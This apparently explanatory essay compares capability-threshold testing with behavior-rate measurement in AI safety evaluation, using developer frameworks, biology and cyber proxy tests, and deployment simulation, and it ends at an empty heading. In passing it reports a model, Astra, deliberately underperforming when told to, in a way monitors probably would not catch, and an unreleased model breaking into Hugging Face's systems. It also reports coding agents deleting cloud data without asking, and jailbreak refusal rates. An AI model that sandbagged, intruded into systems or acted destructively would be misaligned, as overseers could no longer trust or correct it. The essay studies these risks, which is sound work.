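# Capability thresholds and behavior rates in AI safety evaluation

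## Two questions a safety test can ask

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers run safety tests, called evaluations, on language models before and after release. An evaluation normally has a set of inputs, a setup in which the model works on them with its instructions and tools, and a grader, either a person or another model, that decides whether a response counts as an instance of the behavior under study. Evaluators can use these same parts to answer two different questions. One is whether a model can do something dangerous at all, once they have tried hard to make it do so. The other is how often a model does harm when people use it in practice.

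Testing whether a model can help people make weapons is the standard example of asking what a model can do. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 5 for this before release and reported the result in the model's June 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It judged, without being certain, that the model's uplift was limited for people who otherwise lack the ability to make chemical or biological weapons. Uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The number of Claude users who ask about nerve agents has almost no effect on such a finding, because one person with the wrong intentions may be enough to cause harm.

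A chatbot's answers to people in distress call for a different kind of number. Nobody doubts that a chatbot can answer a suicidal user badly, so a test of whether it can would be a waste of effort. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from real traffic instead: in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contain some sign of suicidal thinking. After an update to the model, OpenAI estimated, responses that fell short of its guidelines for such conversations had become 65% less frequent. (It published the size of the fall and left out the level, so a reader cannot work out how many bad answers remained.)

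The harms in these two cases differ in scale and in how much of them anyone has observed. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event, or a connected run of events, with very large losses. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts the scale at tens of thousands of lives, hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy set the human toll lower, at thousands of deaths, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of whether AI agents assist malicious users. The policy also required that an AI model directly cause the devastation and that the devastation would not have happened without it. Present harm is harm that models already do in ordinary use, one conversation or task at a time. It can be grave, as the example of suicide shows. Present harms happen often enough to count,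 but there is no series of AI-caused catastrophes from which to compute a frequency. That is a large part of why people who worry about catastrophes ask what a model is able to do.

### A mean and a maximum

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. The elicitation probability of an input *x*, written *p(x)*, is the chance that one response to *x* shows the behavior being tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In the simplest case, they estimate it by sampling many responses to one prompt and taking the fraction that show the behavior. They found that many prompts have a *p(x)* below 0.01 but above zero, including prompts that the model refused nearly every time.

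The rate question is about the average of *p(x)*:

behavior rate = the mean of *p(x)*, with *x* drawn from an input distribution *D*

An input distribution is the population of prompts or tasks from which the test inputs come, and a rate means little unless that population is stated. Suppose a model mishandled 2% of the messages that show signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of all messages show such signs, so the rate over all messages would be 0.001%, or ten in a million. Both rates would be correct. A deliberately hard test set could give a third. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders scored the model as 91% compliant. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying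 the remaining 9% by the number of suicidal messages would therefore give the wrong number of failures, probably by a wide margin.

The capability question involves no typical user. Let *s* stand for a setup, meaning the instructions, tools, number of attempts and further training that the evaluators give the model, and let *p(x, s)* be the chance of success on input *x* in that setup. Then the question is:

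does any *x* and *s*, within the allowed effort, bring *p(x, s)* above a set level?

Capability is what a model can do under the most favorable combination of prompting, tools and training that an evaluator allows. Finding that combination is called elicitation. The measured result is close to a maximum, but evaluators try only some of the possible combinations, so the best result they find is a lower bound on the true best. They also often look for the best setup and then report its average score over a set of tasks.

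Suppose users send a model each of 1,000 prompts equally often. *p* is 0 for 999 of them and 0.4 for the other.

- The rate is 0.4 divided by 1,000, or 0.04%.
- The maximum is 40%.
- A test on 100 of the prompts, picked at random, includes the bad one 10% of the time. If the evaluators sample a single response to each prompt, they see the bad behavior only 4% of the time.
- Someone who knows the bad prompt and tries it three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

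So 96 out of 100 such tests would produce no failures, even though a well-informed attacker can break the model in a minute.

A second model has a *p* of 0.0004 on every one of the 1,000 prompts, so its rate is also 0.04%. Over a million conversations, both models produce about 400 bad responses, and for a harm that falls on users one at a time, they may be about equally bad. But the second model is much harder for a determined attacker to exploit, because no prompt works better than any other and a 78% chance of success takes about 3,800 tries. An attacker who picked prompts at random would do equally well against either model. The maximum *p* therefore matters to the extent that people can search for the bad prompt or share it with one another.

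Volume brings the two quantities closer together. Jones and colleagues use the term "aggregate risk" for the chance that at least one response among *n* queries shows the behavior. At a rate of 0.04% this is 33% for 1,000 random queries and 98% for 10,000, and the paper notes that deployed models process billions a day. If a single occurrence would be a disaster, a low rate is therefore no comfort by itself. (The vocabulary is a trap here. The paper's "behavior frequency" is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some cutoff, which is not the mean. With a cutoff of 10% the first made-up model has a behavior frequency of 0.1%, and with a cutoff of 50% it has none.)

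The two questions also require different evidence. One clear success shows that a model has an ability, but even many failures don't prove that it lacks one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A failed test is direct evidence only about performance. Estimating a rate doesn't have this asymmetry, since a larger sample narrows the error in both directions. However, the estimate applies to the distribution of inputs that the evaluators sampled, and users may send different inputs.

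### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities. They proposed two types of evaluation for extreme risks. Dangerous-capability evaluations test how capable a model is of causing extreme harm. Their paper lists nine areas to cover, including cyber-offense, persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running. Alignment evaluations test whether a model has "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". They check for behavior such as resisting shutdown, pursuing goals nobody gave the model, and colluding with other AI systems.

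The paper connects the two with a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it does not behave as its developers intend. To release such a model, they would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations. Capability therefore comes first and determines how much evidence about behavior a developer must provide. The paper predicts that this evidence will be harder to get, because a model has to behave well across a very wide range of settings, and a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent shutdown.

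That is how "propensity" came to be used for what alignment evaluations measure. Later authors applied the word to the tests themselves. It now means a model's tendency to behave in a certain way when it could also behave otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes it as what a system "tends" to do, as opposed to what it can do. The same paper notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account. Developers have begun to report on propensities separately, though the coverage is sometimes thin. The propensities chapter of the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model, contains one assessment, of whether the model contradicts what it has learned.

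What to measure and how to summarize it are separate choices, and some disagreements in this area come from confusing them. Either a capability or a propensity can be summarized by its average or by its extreme. An ordinary benchmark score is an average of an ability. A behavior rate is one summary of a propensity, for one population of inputs, but a test can also search for the worst case. Shevlane and colleagues wanted alignment evaluations to cover a breadth of settings and also to search for worst cases with targeted methods, including adversarial methods and honeypots, which are situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

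### Tests that mix the two

Few tests measure ability or tendency alone. For example, if a model could correctly answer 80% of a set of questions about pathogens but refuses nine in ten of them, it scores 8%, and the score alone does not distinguish it from a model that lacks the knowledge. The difference matters once someone finds a way around the refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) addresses this problem by recommending that the model be tested both with and without its safety measures. A version without them may not exist, because developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together. In that case, they have to make a separate helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing.

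Incompetence distorts harm rates in the opposite direction. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studies AI agents that operate a phone and classifies their responses at the decisive moment of each task as safe, unsafe, or a failure to take any relevant action. When the researchers removed the screenshots the agents relied on in a subset of 200 cases, unsafe responses fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the cases in which an agent did something relevant, the unsafe share fell only from about 20% to about 18%, a rough estimate calculated from the reported averages. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in safety therefore came from agents failing to act.

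Some measures combine an agent's ability and willingness to do harm in one score. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, has a harm score from 0 to 1 that reflects how far the agent got with the task. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is meant to distinguish attacks that get a model to do the task from those that stop it refusing but leave it too confused to finish. However, a willing but clumsy agent can get the same score as a skilled agent that usually refuses, so AgentHarm also records refusals separately.

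*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests of propensity confuse it with capability, or with refusal, whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. *PropensityBench* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary, reporting that its propensity scores are largely decoupled from general capability. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet ranks high on ability but shows a much lower propensity than most models ranked above it. However, the paper measured ability by rank on LMArena, a leaderboard built on people's votes between chatbot answers. That rank is not a close guide to how well a model handles PropensityBench's own tasks, so the result does not rule out that the benchmark confuses propensity with capability.

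*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports separate scores for a model's knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of its answers, without combining them into a total. It argues that knowledge alone overstates risk, since a model may know hazardous facts but refuse to share them, and that a high refusal rate understates risk if the few answers that get through are usable. The argument about knowledge holds only to the extent that the refusals are durable.

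Safeguards can change a harm rate without changing the model. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models' responses to users who discuss suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It said it had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its chat product adds to each conversation. A month later, in the card for Claude Opus 5, it reported that this model also depended on the system prompt, handling harmful requests better in the chat product than through the programming interface without one. The rate with the prompt in place is the relevant one for distressed users of the chat product, but it would be a poor guide in a weapons test because the people of most concern may reach the model without those instructions.

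Views on what safety tests should measure fall into roughly three groups. Some researchers hold that where the harm would be catastrophic, decisions should rest on whether a model is capable of causing it at all, and developers' safety frameworks mostly take this approach. Others want evaluators to measure how often harm occurs on realistic inputs, for example by deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past user conversations with an unreleased model. A third group wants to combine ability, tendency and the conditions of use in a single estimate of risk, and some in this group are developing formal models of propensity to do so.

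## The case for asking whether a model can do it at all

The first reason to make decisions about catastrophic risk depend on what a model can do is that average behavior rates mostly reflect users who aren't attackers. Someone who plans to attack a power grid chooses his own inputs, rewrites them when the model refuses, and stops when something works. In the earlier made-up example, a model with a very low average failure rate still usually failed against someone who knew the right prompt.

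Another reason to ask about capability is that there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Even a long record without one would come from weaker models. If no earlier model could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, years without such an attack are very weak evidence about the first model that can.

Safeguards can also fail while the ability underneath them remains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and that the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The prompts are deliberately hard and OpenAI has further filters around the model, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed in practice. But someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without those filters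 and train the refusals away.

A model that cannot do the dangerous thing is safe in that respect whoever uses it and whatever happens to its safeguards, so nobody has to forecast how people or the model will behave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers to argue that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, and it expects early versions of that argument to rely heavily on what the systems cannot do.

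The claim that one success is enough is plausible for a computer worm, which spreads by itself once someone has built it. But a biological weapon takes a long project, and one bad answer from a chatbot does not complete it. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI is less concerned about a single response slipping past one layer of defense, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over several steps. Safeguards that work most of the time may therefore help a lot in biology, even though they would be poor protection against someone who needs only one working exploit.

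### From threat model to safeguards

The main developers use different terms for much the same procedure. OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), and Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective July 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no mitigations were in place.

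A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who would cause the harm, with what resources and by what steps. For biology, OpenAI considers a novice who pursues a known pathogen and an expert who pursues a new one. Its cyber scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Writing out the steps helps evaluators find where people get stuck. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices get stuck in the laboratory, on practical know-how and on working out why an experiment failed, so most of its tests for the novice threat are about troubleshooting.

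A threshold then sets how much ability is too much. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophe and use them. CB-2 covers novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could take such a weapon from design to use with the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

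OpenAI's two levels are High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

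None of these definitions is a test score, and Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators can't ask a model to help release a pathogen and wait to see what happens. They use proxy tasks instead, which are safer tasks that need some of the same skills, and set an indicative threshold on each. OpenAI ran four such tests on Astra for the High level in biology:

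| Proxy test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

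On three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the test of tacit knowledge, it is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were used. The last column counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Counting them this way decides the result for tacit knowledge, where the scores work out to about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. OpenAI's assumption that Astra could have answered all 16 correctly is extreme, but a milder assumption gives the same result. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%.

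After testing and elicitation, evaluators have to decide whether they have shown that the ability is present, ruled it out, or done neither. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies might change that. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of predicting the results of biological experiments, such as which variants of a viral shell will package successfully, and Astra fell short on all four. Three of these tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it says was difficult to do. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reaches CB-1 but not CB-2.

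The finding then determines which safeguards the developer must apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize that risk during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. For models at CB-1, Anthropic promises filters for dangerous conversations, access controls for trusted users exempt from those filters, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security controls. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses.

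### Acting before the tests are settled

Astra's cyber classification shows how developers handle an inconclusive result. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before from a few days of test results. Without waiting for a firmer conclusion, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor all agentic use of it, including in training and evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and by September 1 OpenAI believed that it did.

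Developers should act early because leaving out safeguards that were needed can do far more harm than adding ones that weren't. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the ability, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worth having when *qL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *C/L*. If the preventable loss is 50 times the cost, a developer should act on any probability above 2%, which can mean treating a model as dangerous when it probably isn't. At the Critical level, the danger also begins inside the company, so a developer that kept working normally until its tests were finished would run the risk it was trying to measure.

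OpenAI used both scores and expert judgment to settle the matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. So OpenAI built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

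OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, without suggesting any ideas. The system card reports that Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. That build lacked some of the commercial version's protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Producing a working exploit for the hardened operating system took less than 12 hours. These results are striking, but they cover only two targets, and OpenAI's definition refers to many critical systems. Reading the results as Critical was reasonable, and probably right given the formula above, but the tests did not require that conclusion.

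Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. Precaution also makes the threshold less informative. OpenAI was already preparing for the High level in biology in June 2025. Fifteen months later it still described Astra's classification there as precautionary, and thought that two of the three tests Astra had passed might be too easy to tell strong models apart. If every new model is classified above the threshold from the start, the threshold no longer distinguishes between models, and what matters is whether the safeguards are good enough.

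### What a crossed threshold commits a developer to

Anthropic used to link safeguards to capability thresholds more strictly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

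This is a serious weakening, even if the reason for it is good. Much of a threshold's appeal is that it fixes the response in advance, before a finished model and a competitor's release date can influence the decision. A threshold that leads to a risk analysis is still useful, but it commits the developer to less than one that leads to a halt.

OpenAI has also been changing its safety rules, though in a different direction. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of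 training by trial and reward. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. Those reviews call for stronger evidence of aligned behavior as well as safeguards that match the model's capabilities, and OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back to meet its standards.

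On November 30, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. One proposed measure is perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity measures general ability, not any dangerous skill, so such a limit could apply to a model before anyone had worked out what harm it might do. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. A similar problem led Anthropic to loosen its policy.

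### From test scores to real weapons

A high score on a proxy task does not show that the model would help anyone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best direct evidence on this. In a trial from June to August 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to work either with language models or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

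Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the comparison is very imprecise. A rough calculation from the counts puts the ratio of the two success rates between about 0.2 and 2.8 (95% interval), so the models may have been useless or may have more than doubled a novice's chances. There were also signs of a modest benefit in the smaller steps. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the study's pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

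Even so, the result ought to worry people who infer threat levels directly from written tests. With four successes among 77 people, the true completion rate with a model's help was probably no higher than about 13% under the trial's conditions. Models of that period did not turn novices into competent virologists. Defenders of thresholds can reply that models have improved considerably since mid-2025, that people are getting better at using them, and that the trial did not test experts, who are the concern at the Critical level and at CB-2. These points are true, so the trial can't rule out danger from the models of late 2026, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The High classification in biology is easier to defend as a precaution than as a finding about what novices can now do, and OpenAI more or less acknowledges this in its wording.

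### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the way the question is posed. Whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and for what, and a model usually lacks that information. The same persuasive email could be marketing or the start of a fraud. They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in systems that scan email for dangerous links, and that evaluators should ask how much risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

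The skill that lets Astra break into a browser also lets it find flaws for the browser's maintainers to fix, and OpenAI reported the flaws to them. Whether such a model makes software more or less secure depends on who gets access first and how fast people install the fixes, neither of which a capability test measures. OpenAI's threat model also includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts to do something harmful, and inspecting single answers will not reliably catch them.

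Defenders can accept most of this. The frameworks treat a crossed threshold as a reason to look at safeguards, access and security, which are largely matters outside the model, and not as proof that the model is unsafe. Anthropic calls the entries on its list capability "or usage" thresholds, and the one on sabotage applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Uplift is also measured against the tools people already had. Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for adversarial testing as an early warning, which is close to the purpose of a threshold.

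The objection is also much stronger against the claim that having an ability makes a model unsafe, which depends on the setting, than against the claim that lacking it makes a model safe. A model that really lacks an ability is safe in that respect in every setting. The advice to rely on outside defenses is also more convincing for fraudulent email, where filters exist and a failure costs money, than for a new pathogen, where outside defenses are limited and may come too late.

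### Whether a test can show that an ability is missing

A model's inability to do something is useful as evidence of safety only if tests can establish it, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) deny that current tests can. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because of the asymmetry between successes and failures described earlier. They accept that evaluations can assess some misuse risks, given enough effort, but don't think evaluations should be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

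Developers agree that tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results for Astra a lower bound and says that further prompting or training, longer runs, or different tools might bring out more capability. The cyber tests show how much results can depend on the evaluator. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, using their own targets and setup, saw it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two results are compatible because the targets and setups differed, but someone who had only Irregular's results might well have concluded that Astra was below the Critical threshold.

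One reply is to choose proxy tasks that are easier than the harmful task, so that failure is stronger evidence of inability. OpenAI makes this argument about a test in which Astra predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The model gets about half of the measurements to learn from, which makes the task more constrained than designing something new, so a poor score may indicate that the model lacks the harder ability too. The argument is sound when the proxy is a step toward the harm and the test works as intended, but some tests don't work as intended. In another protein test, which OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored 0.0%, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model knows that much less biology, so the zero probably reflects a problem with the test rather than a lack of ability.

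A second reply is that a developer only needs to know that the people in its threat model, with their money, skill and time, could not get the dangerous ability out of the model. The developer doesn't need an upper bound on everything the model could ever do. If evaluators try harder than those people could and still fail to elicit the ability, that is good evidence that those people would fail too. This argument is strongest for novices and small groups, and much weaker for a state that steals the weights and can spend years on them. It also assumes that the model does its best in the tests. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose when told to, and that OpenAI's monitors would probably not catch this reliably.

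Developers can also leave a safety margin and test again. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches them. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already assessed. This limits how long a finding such as "not CB-2" can go without review. However, Anthropic's policy requires no separate analysis when someone invents a better tool or technique for a model already in use, so any resulting gain in ability may not be assessed until the next regular report.

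## The case for measuring how often harm occurs

A capability threshold does not help a company decide whether its next chatbot will treat users better than the current one. Both models can give a dangerous answer, and with hundreds of millions of users, both eventually will. The company needs to know how many bad answers people will get and how much damage those answers will do:

expected harm = rate × volume × severity

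The expected total harm from a behavior is the number of interactions, times the rate at which the behavior occurs, times the average harm each time it occurs. If there are several kinds of harm, the total is the sum of these products for each kind. The formula holds even if bad answers come in clusters, because an expected total doesn't depend on whether the events are independent. It assumes that harms to different people add up, which is reasonable for harassment or bad medical advice.

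Even a small rate of harm matters when a model produces many responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. At an illustrative volume of a billion responses a day, that would be 86,000 violations a day. Halving the rate would prevent 43,000 of them, even if anyone who tried could still get the model to write abuse.

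Severity matters just as much as frequency, and a single rate can hide it. OpenAI grades misconduct by its coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4. When it simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, 13.62% of the tasks produced a flag at level 1 or 2, for faults such as overstated confidence, and 0.063% produced one at level 3 or above, for actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. Minor flags outnumbered serious ones by about 216 to 1, so a total count would mostly reflect the minor ones. But the serious ones would account for most of the harm if they were more than about 216 times as bad on average, and losing a company's data could easily be that much worse than reading an overconfident summary.

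Scores on hard prompts can rank models that are all able to give a bad answer. On prompts about self-harm, for example, OpenAI scored seven of its models between 91.7% and 98.7% safe. But such scores are a poor guide to what users experience. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the model's responses to hard prompts about harassment were unsafe. That is about 320 times the rate OpenAI estimated for a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, where 0.056% of responses would violate the policy before any filters outside the model.

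### Distressed users and bad answers

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on suicidal users, mentioned earlier, were part of a larger set that covered three kinds of sensitive conversation. OpenAI estimated how common each kind was, how much less often an updated GPT-5 responded badly in real traffic, and how the model scored on hard test conversations:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in bad responses in traffic | Score on hard test, before and after |
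|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the shares of users into head counts: 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These counts assume 800 million weekly users, a figure that Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They measure how many people a bad answer might hurt, not how many people got one. If ChatGPT gained 100 million users, the counts would probably rise even if every response were flawless.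 The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially, partly because detecting something so rare produces many false alarms.

The last two columns measure the model's behavior, and their results sometimes differ. For psychosis and mania, the share of bad responses on the hard test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while OpenAI estimated that the share in traffic fell by 65%. For emotional reliance, the share fell by 94% on the hard test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide, it fell by 61% on the hard test and 65% in traffic. Both measures showed improvement in all three cases, but in two of them the hard test overstated the improvement for users.

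None of these figures shows how often bad responses occur in actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial measurement. The OpenAI team used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Out of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.4, the graders flagged 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, 5.2 for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 for encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

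Dividing these rates by the shares of messages in the table does not reliably show how often a person in distress gets a bad answer. For suicide, the division gives 3.7 bad responses for every 50 messages with signs of suicidal thinking, or about 7%, but for emotional reliance it gives 107%, which is impossible. The two sets of figures come from different months, models and groups of users, and they probably define each category differently. We therefore still don't know the chance that a bad answer follows a message with signs of suicidal thinking, which is the figure that matters most to a suicidal user.

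The same caution applies to later figures. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that disallowed responses on mental health would fall from about 30 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 to 20 per 100,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are several times that of GPT-5.4. Part of the difference may be real, at least for GPT-5.5, which responded safely 82.0% of the time in simulated conversations with users in mental distress, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had also changed its simulation in the meantime.

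### Replaying conversations with a new model

A rate measured in traffic arrives too late to affect the decision to release a model. Deployment simulation is a way to estimate the rate beforehand. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and delete the rest.
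2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses, to find kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Apply a grader with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehavior. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare.

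Users have already supplied the inputs in roughly the right proportions, so evaluators don't have to invent test prompts or guess what will go wrong. The forecast can also be checked against what happens after release, which is usually not possible for capability findings. Deployment data can show within weeks that a forecast of 12 violations per 100,000 responses was wrong. But if a developer concludes that a model can't help build a weapon and no attack follows, the conclusion may have been correct, or perhaps nobody tried.

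The conversations came from four models, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and API use. Of the 20 categories, 11 concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or violence, and nine mostly concerned dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

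The main test used GPT-5.4. The team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the figures it compared its method with, and both corrections made the method look worse.

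### How good the forecasts were

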